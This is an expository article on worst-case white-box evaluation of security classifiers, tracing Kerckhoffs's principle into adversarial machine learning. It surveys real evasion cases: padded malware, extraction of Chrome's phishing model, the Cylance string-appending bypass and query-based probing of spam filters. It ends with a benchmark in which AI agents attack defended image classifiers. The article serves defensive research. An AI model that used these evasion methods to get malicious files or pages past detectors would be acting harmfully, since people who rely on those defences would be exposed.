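# Worst-case white-box evaluation of security classifiers: when to assume an attacker who knows everything

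## Security classifiers, attackers and the case for assuming full knowledge

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels inputs such as files, web pages, emails or network flows as malicious or benign. Its developers train it on past examples of both kinds and then use it to decide what to block. Attackers have an incentive to evade it, which means getting a malicious input labelled benign after training is over. A white-box evaluation tests how well a classifier resists evasion by an attacker who knows it completely. Researchers have disagreed for about twenty years over whether it makes sense to test against such an attacker.

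A simple hypothetical malware detector scans a program file without running it and looks for calls to particular system functions. Each call has a weight learned in training: +4 for deleting backups, +3 for encrypting files in bulk, −2 for opening a print dialogue, −2 for loading a spell-checker, and 0 for reading the clock. The detector adds up the weights and flags any program that scores above 4. Ransomware that deletes backups and encrypts files in bulk scores 7, so the detector flags it. If the ransomware's author then adds the print and spell-checker calls in a branch that never runs, the score drops to 3 and the detector passes the program, even though it does the same harm as before.

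*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, notes that inserting code that never executes can evade detectors that examine files statically, but not detectors that monitor the program as it runs. Even this crude attack therefore requires some knowledge of the target. The attacker must also produce a real file that works as a program (the problem space), although the detector processes only a list of numbers (the feature space).

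### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies the goal, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker a system is tested against. Biggio and Roli add a strategy, the attack that best serves the goal given what the attacker knows and can do, and they treat finding it as an optimisation problem.

The ransomware author's goal is to get one family of programs past the detector while it otherwise works normally. Other attackers might want to make the detector useless to its legitimate users, or to extract private information from it. An attacker's capabilities cover whether they can tamper with the training data or only with the finished model's inputs, and which modifications they can make, called the allowed changes. In the example, the ransomware author can add dead code but can't delete the encryption call, because the program would stop being ransomware.

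Biggio and Roli's scheme divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (the weights, in the example). An attacker who lacks some of these can build a surrogate model to stand in for the target and work out the attack on that.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
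| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | known | known | known | known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | similar data | known | known | estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | similar data | known | substitute | estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | similar data | partly guessed | substitute | estimated |

"Zero knowledge" is a misleading name, as Biggio and Roli more or less concede. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, can guess what sort of files its makers trained it on, and must have some idea which changes to a file could affect the score.

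Definitions of "white-box" also vary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines it as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and lists access to the training data as a form of *black-box* access. Biggio and Roli count the training data as part of full knowledge. Someone who has stolen the model file but not the training data is therefore a white-box attacker under only the first definition. For evasion this difference rarely matters, since the algorithm and parameters already determine every label the model will give. Leaving a defence out of what the attacker knows matters much more. If the detector sits behind a filter that strips dead code, an attacker who knows the weights but not the filter will waste a lot of effort. A claim of white-box testing therefore needs to list what the attacker had access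 to.

### From field ciphers to open design

The habit of assuming the enemy has full knowledge comes from military cryptography. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. One was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. Kerckhoffs was referring to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines, and the key stayed secret. Another requirement was that correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

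Kerckhoffs's reason was practical. If enough people carried the system, any military engagement in which one of them took part could compromise it, even if no clerk betrayed it.

Some authorities argued that a cipher only has to resist for three or four hours, because battlefield orders don't matter for longer than that, and that changing the key repairs any damage. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the relieving army, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later one in the same key. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but thought an army would be wrong to count on using it through the upheavals of a long campaign.

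Later retellings tend to reduce all this to "no security through obscurity". Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reissued English translation, complain that people often forget the clause about replacing the key. Petitcolas, who put the French text online, adds that the rule doesn't require anyone to publish a method, only to design it as if it were public. Both points matter for classifiers, where it isn't obvious what would serve as the key.

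In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the assumption its best-known form, that the enemy "knows the system being used". Shannon adopted it partly to make the mathematics tractable, and gave two replies to the objection that it was unrealistic. First, uncertainty about the system can be treated as part of the key. For example, if the enemy can't tell which of three ciphers is in use, the choice among them counts as additional key, with a probability for each cipher. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Shannon compared this to game theory, where the analyst assumes that the opponent discovers one's strategy.

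Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into computing in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their list of design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course, includes "open design", the principle that protection should rest on the possession of keys or passwords and never on the ignorance of attackers. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it. They also thought secrecy was unrealistic for a system with wide distribution. A footnote anticipates much of the later argument about classifiers. It records a dissent, chiefly from people used to military security, who accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on ignorance but still wanted the design kept secret, because secrecy might make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the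 risk of getting caught.

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes a habit of thought rather than a rule about secrecy. Engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security people think about how to make them fail. Bruce Schneier's example is a children's ant farm that came with a card to post off for the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by mail; Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintended failures, such as those caused by floods and lightning, but security deals with failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose.

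### How the assumption reached machine learning

The assumption first came into machine learning from game theory. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter was a naive Bayes model, which adds up evidence word by word much as the toy detector adds up calls. The adversary incurs a penalty for each change to a message and earns a reward if the message gets through. The best attack is the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that closes the gap between the message's score and the threshold (a gap of 3, for the ransomware). The adversary makes those changes only if the penalty is below the reward. Dalvi and colleagues computed that attack and then built a filter that anticipates it. In their spam experiments, the new filter could greatly outperform an ordinarily trained one.

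To compute the best attack, they had to assume "Complete Information", meaning that each side knows the other's costs and rewards, and the adversary also knows the learned model, including its probabilities. They called this assumption standard in game theory but admitted it was unlikely to hold in practice, though each side could probably make a rough guess at this information.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of full knowledge "unrealistic" and studied how an attacker might do without it. Their attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it passes, then sends more messages to see which get through. The goal is to find a message that passes with few changes from the desired spam, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. For a filter that checks which words are present, the method starts from the legitimate message and moves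 it towards the desired spam. It undoes differences between the two one at a time, or swaps two differences for a single new one, and keeps each step that still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that when all changes count equally, the result never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes.

They then tried it on two simulated filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The attacker worked from word lists of 1,000 or 23,000 English words, against filters with almost 290,000 features. In more than half of the successful runs, the cost of the disguised spam was no more than 17% above the true minimum, and in the worst run it was 50% above. The attacker needed a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list, and nearly 6.5 million in the worst case. The cost and query figures leave out the runs that never got started,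 which were 16% against one filter and 28% against the other. Because this attacker didn't know the weights, it needed a great many test messages, but the final attack was only a little worse. The attacker's ignorance therefore helps mainly those defenders who can notice or limit the probing.

By the end of the 2010s, Kerckhoffs's rule from cryptography had become standard advice. Carlini and colleagues cite it and say a defender can't reasonably expect the defence algorithm to stay secret, even in a black-box threat model. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences and found an inappropriate threat model at least partly present in more than half. They recommend that researchers focus on white-box attacks "where possible", also citing Kerckhoffs. The finding supports this recommendation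 less than it seems to, because the fault they counted was neglect of attacks on the machine learning itself, and a paper could fix that with a careful test against a less-informed attacker.

### Why full knowledge counts as conservative

An ordinary accuracy test averages over typical inputs, while a worst-case evaluation looks for the most damaging attack the threat model allows. Carlini and colleagues show that random testing is a poor substitute for worst-case evaluation, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker, who doesn't sample at random, could find. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

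They measure worst-case loss with a formula in which the attacker may move an input only a small distance. Distance is a poor fit for malware, where the new file may look quite different so long as it still does its job. Writing $A(x)$ for the set of allowed variants of an input $x$, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $f$ is the classifier and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The formula takes the highest loss among each input's allowed variants, then averages over inputs. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and every $x$ is malicious, the result is the share of malicious files with at least one allowed variant that the classifier labels benign.

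Assuming full knowledge is conservative because the formula doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. For a fixed $A(x)$, an attacker with partial knowledge still submits some variant from that set, and the loss on that variant can't exceed the maximum over the set. An attacker with full knowledge and enough computing time can find the maximum. Queries give the less-informed attacker no advantage, because someone who holds a copy of the model can query the copy. In the ransomware example, an author who may add only two calls and knows the weights picks the print dialogue and the spell-checker. An author who is guessing can at best match that choice, and might instead pick the clock, which has weight 0, and stay blocked.

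Carlini and colleagues note that a classifier that withstands the best attack under full knowledge also withstands every attack under less knowledge, but that the reverse doesn't hold. The argument is sound, but it only compares attackers who are allowed the same changes, so it doesn't cover one who can alter a file in ways the test left out. It also concerns the best attack that exists, which the tester may not have found. Computing the maximum damage exactly is usually intractable, so testers approximate it by searching. Biggio and Roli describe perfect-knowledge tests as giving "empirical upper bounds" on the damage, which is right only if the search was good. If the search is careless, a white-box test can find less damage than a determined attacker could do without access to the model.

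Failure under full knowledge is harder to interpret, and most of the dispute is about how to respond to it. Defenders of the assumption say that a less-informed attacker will learn more, or won't need to. Details leak, as Kerckhoffs and Shannon expected, and an input developed on a surrogate model often fools the real target too. Attackers also improve. Biggio and Roli recount how spammers moved their text into images in 2005, then began adding noise to the images once filters could extract the text, and they urge designers to simulate such moves before deployment. Critics reply that real attackers seldom have or need the model, so a team that concentrates on hardening a classifier against a perfectly informed opponent may be neglecting easier and more likely attacks. Carlini and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a test of a spam detector against people who can't directly access the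 model should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. Both sides accept that the likely attacker does no better than the best-informed one, but they disagree about how much worse the likely attacker does, and for how long.

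## Deciding what may be kept secret

Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender to keep a key secret. A white-box evaluation that gives the attacker the model, its parameters and its defences may leave the defender with no secret, so it can be stricter than the principle requires. The principle justifies such a test only if nothing in the classifier, including its trained weights, is suitable as a key.

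Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, citing Kerckhoffs's principle as one reason. But they accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with encryption keys, if the defender can justify it.

### What makes a good key

*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms. It is easy to use different keys in different places and at different times, which limits the damage from losing one, but hard to vary an algorithm. The owner of a random key can also calculate how much guessing it would take to find the key, which nobody can do for a secret algorithm.

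Carlini and colleagues turn this into two conditions for machine learning. The secret must be easily replaceable, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one if it leaks. It must also be nonextractable, which means that someone who can query the system should learn nothing about the secret from the answers. A defence that draws new random numbers for each input has a legitimate secret, because the attacker may know the distribution but can't know the numbers drawn. A defence that adds one fixed random vector to the model's output does not, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

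The second condition is more usable if it means that the queries an attacker can realistically make shouldn't reveal enough to help them. Taken literally, it would rule out almost everything, because every answer a classifier gives depends on its weights and so reveals something about them.

### The parts of a classifier

The table applies the two conditions to the main parts of a classifier. Only the verdict on fresh randomness comes from Carlini and colleagues.

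| Part | Easily replaceable? | Safe from queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | no | partly, but easy to guess |
| Feature set | no | no |
| Training data | rarely | mostly |
| Decision threshold | yes | no |
| Fresh randomness | yes, automatically | yes |
| Keyed preprocessing step | depends on the design | depends on the design |
| Trained weights | yes, but old attacks still work | only if queries are few |

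Replacing the algorithm means redesigning the product, and there aren't many algorithms to choose from. Shannon would treat the attacker's uncertainty about which algorithm was chosen as a key. But if the attacker considers eight algorithms equally likely, that key is only three bits long, compared with 128 or more for a modern cipher.

The feature set is a worse candidate for secrecy. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes an attacker who sends PDF files to a malware detector to discover which attributes it uses, then redesigns the malicious file to avoid them. The defender can't simply pick new features in response, since only some properties of a file separate malware from ordinary documents.

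Training data is harder to reconstruct from a classifier's answers, though probing can leak facts about the files in it. It is a poor secret mainly because it is hard to replace once leaked. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites an extreme case from medicine, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions that took 20 years to collect. Malware is easier to collect, but attackers wrote the malicious half of that data, so it was never much of a secret.

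Keeping the decision threshold secret gains little. A defender can change it in seconds, but an attacker can also find it quickly by sending less and less suspicious-looking files until one passes. In the toy detector, which flags scores above 4, the padded ransomware got through with a score of 3. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would stop it, but would also flag a legitimate tool that only encrypts files in bulk and also scores 3. Biggio and colleagues point out that such adjustments defeat only attacks that barely get through. They therefore model an attacker who looks for the file that the classifier most confidently labels benign.

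Fresh randomness meets both conditions for an acceptable secret, but it can still be a weak defence. If it cuts an attack's chance of success to 10% per attempt, a spammer who sends the message 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one copy through.

A keyed preprocessing step would use a secret key to decide how the system transforms each input. The key might, for example, select 500 of 1,000 available features for the model to use. There are about $2^{995}$ possible selections, so guessing the right one is hopeless. But if the system returns a score, the attacker can alter one feature at a time and see whether the score changes, which reveals the whole key in about a thousand queries. Even without queries, an attack that alters many features at once will probably alter enough of the selected ones to succeed. Knowing half the key may therefore be enough, though half of a cipher's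 key doesn't usually let anyone read half the message. The designer of a keyed step has to show that attacks made without the key fail. Carlini and colleagues' conditions don't include this requirement, presumably because it can be taken for granted with a good cipher.

### Replacing a leaked model

Trained weights are the most plausible key, since the defender can generate new ones by retraining. They meet the second condition less well, because an attacker may be able to infer them from the detector's outputs. If the toy detector reported its scores, five test programs, each containing a different one of the five calls, would reveal all five weights. Larger models are harder to copy, especially if the defender returns only labels and limits queries.

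The bigger problem is that replacing a model's weights doesn't restore security the way replacing a key does. Shan and colleagues studied what happens after someone breaks into a server and steals an image classifier. Attacks developed on the stolen model succeeded 97.2% of the time against that model and 86.6% against its replacement, even though they had trained the replacement to differ from the original. Models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes because they learn similar boundaries between classes.

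Shan and colleagues try to fix this with a system called Neo. Neo trains each new version of the model with additional computer-generated images unrelated to the task, using a different kind for each label. One version might learn to label stop signs as cats, and another to label them as ships. The added images lower accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point, but they change how the model responds to unusual ones.

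Neo then compares the new model with the leaked ones. An attack tuned on a leaked model fits that model suspiciously well and the new one a little less well, whereas an ordinary image fits both about equally. For an input $x$, the filter computes

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{j}\Big[\ell\big(F_{\text{new}}(x),\,y\big) - \ell\big(F_j(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the label the new model gives to $x$, $j$ runs over the leaked models, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is low when a model is confident in $y$. The filter flags $x$ as an attack if $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a cutoff set on ordinary images.

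After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images. An attacker who steals several versions can tune an attack on all of them to avoid fitting any one too closely. When the attacker had seven versions of one classifier, the filter's catch rate fell to 81%. Shan and colleagues count a model as recovered while attacks succeed no more than 20% of the time. By that standard, Neo survived an average of 7 to 11 breaches, depending on the task and the attack, while earlier methods adapted to the same purpose survived fewer than two. Seven attacks designed to defeat Neo lowered its average by at most 1.7 breaches.

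These figures are probably optimistic for a security classifier. All the tests used images, and the attacker could make only small changes to them, a limit that malware authors don't face. At a 5% false alarm rate, a mail service would lose 50,000 of every million legitimate messages. When no false alarms were allowed, Neo withstood only about four breaches. The filter also has to run every leaked model on every input. After seven breaches, this raised the time per image from 5 to 35 milliseconds on the smallest task, and the next thief would get all the old models at once. The defense also can't start until the owner notices the theft.

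Neo does respect Kerckhoffs's principle, however. Shan and colleagues let the attacker know the whole method, including the image generator, and keep secret only the training data and the choice of extra images, which they store offline. That choice works as the key, and it meets the condition of replaceability, though replacing it requires training a model. They mostly assume nonextractability, since they give the attacker only limited queries to the new version and rely on other defences to prevent copying. In one test, they let the attacker discover the filter's cutoff by querying. Most of the resulting attacks failed against the new model, but 37% of those that worked on it also got past the filter.

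### Query-only attackers and ignorant ones

If a defender controls queries tightly, it seems reasonable to test against an attacker who has no copy of the weights. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) defends this kind of test. It reviews 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacks against machine learning. Of the 24 that considered defences, most assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge. The paper praises the few that didn't, arguing that less-informed attackers are a likely threat in practice.

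An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper agreed that attackers with perfect knowledge are rare, but asked them to separate two cases. The reviewer thought it reasonable for a defence to assume that the attacker can only send queries, but unreasonable for it to work only because the attacker "doesn't know what the defender is doing". Apruzzese and colleagues called the point legitimate and agreed that it would be better if every defence withstood perfect knowledge. They complained that reviewers may reject a paper merely because its attacker knows less, even when the paper makes a good case that such attackers are common.

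This answer is fair, but it doesn't settle where a given defence belongs. The owner can settle that by imagining that the design has been published. Suppose the owner of the toy detector limits each customer to ten scans a day. Attackers who read about the limit still have to live with it or open more accounts. Now suppose the owner instead adds a secret rule that blocks any program with a spell-checker call in a branch that never runs. The rule works well until the ransomware's author hears about it and moves the call. Testing the scan limit with only the weights withheld is in the spirit of Kerckhoffs, with the weights as an imperfect key. The owner learns very little from testing the secret rule against someone who has never heard of it.

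Carlini and colleagues say there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against it. They later regretted not explaining that purpose, and discouraged others from citing the paper to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

Researchers use "white-box" to mean different things, so readers can't tell from the label what a test kept secret from the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box terms and stating what the attacker knows about each component, including any preprocessing.

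### Secrecy as an extra layer

A secret that fails both conditions might still slow some attackers down, as the dissenters in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote thought. Biggio and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view. They say that designing for attackers who don't know the features or the algorithm may add security, but that this depends on a degree of secrecy that may not be practical, so they treat obscurity as a complement to secure design. The standard reply is that people come to rely on the extra layer of secrecy, and Biggio and colleagues themselves warn that relying on unjustified secrets can lead to catastrophic vulnerabilities that nobody foresaw. A sensible precaution is to measure the classifier without that layer and rely only on that result.

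In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to explain why cryptographers distrust secrecy while soldiers strongly favor it. In his model, the answer depends on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Publishing the plan of a military base mostly helps the enemy, whereas publishing source code may bring in outsiders who find and fix its flaws. Secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well when attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. Swire's draft included a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt, as Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) noted.

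The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that anyone can run a program as many times as an attack needs. Swire answered that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system (Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Both points apply to classifiers. A criminal can install an antivirus product at home and test files against it as often as they like. A filter on a mail provider's server reveals much less per attempt, because it may discard a message without telling the sender.

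The CITP post replies that Swire slightly misses the point of the rule against obscurity, which is to be careful about which secrets one relies on. A navy sending a troopship across an ocean keeps the route secret because it has no better way to protect the ship. Trained weights are a little like that route. The defender can change them, but only to other weights that do the same job, just as the ship can only take routes to the same port.

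*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Ross Anderson, 2002) argues that in an ideal world openness helps attack and defence equally. In its model, testers find and remove flaws at random, and after a long period of testing $t$ the chance that the next test exposes a flaw is roughly $K/t$, where $K$ depends on the initial quality of the code. If secrecy makes flaws $\lambda$ times harder for everyone to find, the attacker's chance of finding one falls by a factor of $\lambda$. But the defenders have also done the equivalent of only $t/\lambda$ of testing, which raises the attacker's chance by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

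The effects of access don't cancel if defenders test with full access and attackers work without it. The attacker's chance is then about $K/(\lambda t)$. A company can arrange this by running white-box tests in-house and keeping the classifier private, so under the mathematical model it doesn't have to choose between thorough testing and secrecy. Anderson doubted that the advantage would last for commercial software, because outside testers without the source code soon do far more testing than the insiders did.

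Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls the consternation when people read the theorem as a claim about real systems. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) gives the standard reply that attack and defence aren't symmetrical, because attackers need only one error while defenders have to find them all. Anderson had already given an extreme example of a system with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and so has roughly a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses. Classifiers may be even harder to defend, since retraining a model on one successful evasion doesn't reliably remove the others.

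In that example, a secret that makes searching ten times slower adds 9,000 hours to the attacker's work, no matter how little the defender has fixed. That is about a year for one person working round the clock, but a thousand attackers who share their results would finish in nine hours.

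## Estimating how long secrecy and attacker inexperience will last

A company that tests its classifier only against attackers who lack the model is predicting that the model will stay private until the company can replace it, and that attackers who do get a copy will need some time to learn how to exploit it. Whether the first prediction holds depends mainly on where the model runs and how much of its output outsiders can see.

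### Software on the user's machine

The simplest way to obtain a classifier is to install the product that contains it. Vendors have good reasons to put classifiers on users' machines. For example, a classifier in the browser can examine a page exactly as the user would see it and block it in time. But anyone who installs the product has the model, its parameters and the code that computes the features. Encryption and obfuscation only make these harder to extract, because the program has to undo that protection to run.

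In 2016 Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, described how they took apart the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which had more than a billion users. The filter was a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a score $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = W_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} W_i \prod_{j} V_{ij}$$

Chrome treated a page as suspicious if $s$ was at least 0.5. The first weight, $W_1$, is a constant. Every other weight belongs to a rule, and the $V_{ij}$ are the values of the page features in that rule, usually 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Because the formula multiplies these values, a rule with two features counts only when the page has both.

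Liang and colleagues read all the weights out of the running browser. The features were harder to recover because Google had stored them as hashes, which cannot be reversed. But a hash only protects something that is hard to guess, and these features were mostly words, short phrases and parts of web addresses. In about a day of computing, the researchers recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, which gave them 1,807 of the 2,130 rules (84.8%) in full and another 196 in part.

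The incomplete copy was enough for Liang and colleagues to alter 100 recent phishing pages so that Chrome flagged none of them. When they added only page elements that the filter associated with legitimate sites, they needed 2.2 on average and at most six. Six added phrases lowered the score of one imitation bank login page from 0.9986 to 0.2784.

Google later added a second classifier, a neural network that examines a screenshot of the page. In 2023 Miao, Feng and colleagues reported in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they had extracted the whole model, a file of about 3 MB. They altered 135 real phishing pages that it had been catching, and all 135 evaded it. They also found that the 2016 technique still worked against the older filter. Chrome regularly downloads updated versions of its phishing model, so Google had been able to replace the weights throughout those seven years,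 but this evidently hadn't stopped the old technique from working. However, the researchers found that fairly light defences let the new classifier catch most of the altered pages again.

Antivirus software has the same problem. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how a small security firm analysed Cylance's malware detector. The product contained an encrypted model file and everything needed to use it. The firm worked out how the detector converted a program into about 7,000 features and then a score, and found that the score relied heavily on text in the file. Adding the same collection of text to each program got all ten of the most prominent malware programs of May 2019 past the detector, along with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success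 rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%, and adds that an attacker would need little effort either way.

Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and released a patch three days later. On 7 September, 51 days after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber wrote that the same trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the enterprise edition, but Skylight couldn't check this. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The time to the first patch may therefore understate how long a defender needs to recover from a leak.

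Phone software leaks in the same way. Apple designed NeuralHash to compare users' photos with known images of child sexual abuse by giving similar-looking images the same fingerprint. In August 2021, before Apple had switched the system on, a developer found the model in existing Apple software and published a way to rebuild it. Within about a day, other people had produced pairs of unrelated images with matching fingerprints. Apple told the news site Motherboard that the model they had used was a generic version, not the final one. Apple's design also included a second, private fingerprint check on its servers, so it had planned for at least some failures of the check on the phone.

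*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 41% didn't protect their models at all. The researchers used unsophisticated methods to extract models from 66% of the apps that had some protection. Most of these models weren't there to block attacks, so the figures are better evidence of app developers' habits than of security vendors'.

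Researchers or hobbyists did all of these extractions, and none of the accounts describes criminals doing the same. That is weak evidence that criminals haven't, since they have no reason to announce it. The cases show that extraction is feasible, but not how often people do it. The prudent forecast is that a model shipped to customers stops being secret on the day of release.

### Published parts and shared data

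Companies also publish parts of their systems. Google has released Magika, a model that helps Gmail identify attachments' file types. Liang and colleagues had an easier job because most of Chrome's code is open source, and Skylight Cyber got useful hints from patents and public talks. An attacker usually gains one component or a description of the design this way, and still has to guess how the rest of the system behaves. The defender can list what it has published and include all of it in the attacker's knowledge when testing, so it doesn't need to forecast these disclosures.

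Data that other people can see is harder to keep track of. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like on a network and flags anything too different. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a simple version that averages its training examples and measures how far each new one lies from the average:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } \lVert x - c\rVert > r$$

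They argued that an attacker who can watch traffic to the same application will see roughly the data the detector learned from, so they assumed that the attacker always knows the trained model precisely.

If a detector uses the average of $n$ independent examples, an attacker can estimate that average from $m$ other examples from the same source. The typical distance between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical distance of one example from the true average. With 10,000 examples each, the attacker's estimate is typically off by about 1.4% of $\sigma$. This method requires the attacker to already be in a position to watch the traffic. For more complicated models, training on similar data gives only a similar model, whose parameters may be quite different.

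### Scores and queries

A classifier on the vendor's own server reveals much less to attackers, unless its outputs include unnecessary detail. Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses, used to put spam scores in message headers. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records that an attacker could collect these scores, build a copycat model and use it to write emails that would score better. Researchers at Silent Break Security had done this under the name Proof Pudding, which PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classes as an exercise, not a criminal attack. They used their copycat model against the live system and never had Proofpoint's own weights.

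Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the vulnerability's severity at 3.7 out of 10. It explains that the exposed number was an intermediate score that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It adds that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also had a newer engine that updates in real time and separately for each recipient. Outsiders could collect scores from bounce messages, which a well-configured system wouldn't send.

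A vendor has an interest in making such a flaw look small, and frequent updates help only if they invalidate what the attacker has learned. But the point about separate scoring for each recipient is strong, because an attacker with a test mailbox can learn how the filter treats that mailbox, and it may treat the victim's differently. Proofpoint also says that customers can remove the score header without affecting the product's core functionality, so the leak was easy to avoid.

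How much an attacker can learn from queries depends on what each answer contains. If Google had kept the 2016 Chrome filter on a server that returned exact scores, each score would have given an attacker who already knew the rules one linear equation in the 2,130 unknown weights, so 2,130 suitably chosen pages would have revealed them all. If the server answered only "blocked" or "passed", each answer would carry at most one bit of information, and determining 2,130 arbitrary weights to 16 bits each would take at least 34,080 answers. At a limit of ten queries a day, one account would need more than nine years, but a hundred accounts could finish in about five weeks. The protection therefore depends on how well the provider can detect accounts run by the same attacker.

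An attacker may need much less than an exact copy of the model. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out that a surrogate trained on the model's answers can be enough, and Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers managed without a surrogate. The theoretical minimum for copying a model is therefore a poor guide to how long evading it will take.

Some server-side systems are very hard to study from outside. For example, a mail filter that silently discards messages gives an attacker little to observe unless they control a mailbox with that provider. Liang and colleagues' attack recovered nothing from Google's separate server-side phishing classifier, which they note was trained offline on millions of examples.

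Even so, a hidden classifier can't stop an input that never reaches it. Chrome sent a page's address to Google for further checks only if the filter on the user's machine found the page suspicious. A phishing page that fooled the local filter also avoided the server's checks, at least by that path. A forecast has to start from a system's most exposed part if that part controls which inputs reach the others.

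### Theft and insiders

Papernot warns that an insider could leak a hidden model. A leak can give the attacker more than installing the product would. Someone who breaks into the right server might take the current weights, old versions, the training data, and perhaps the plans for the next model. Shan and colleagues designed their recovery system for this kind of theft.

The risk of theft depends mainly on how widely the model is shared. A model that three engineers can copy is safer than one stored on hundreds of servers and in several contractors' test environments, because fewer people and systems can leak it. Kerckhoffs distrusted secrets shared across an army for much the same reason. Access controls and logs can lower the risk or help the owner notice a theft sooner, but they can't recover a stolen copy. Because the owner may never learn of a theft, this route is the hardest to estimate,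 and a company with no known thefts shouldn't assume that the rate is zero.

### Whether attackers are getting better

An attacker who has a model may still not know how to defeat it, and breaking a well-defended classifier has usually required specialists. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They gave the agents the source code of 75 defended image classifiers and asked them to alter 1,000 images slightly to fool each one. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

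Of the 75 defences, 24 came from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. The other 51 were research implementations, often messy and poorly documented. The table combines these results with those in the July version of the study by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Attacking system | Exercise-style defences broken | Real research defences broken |
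|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
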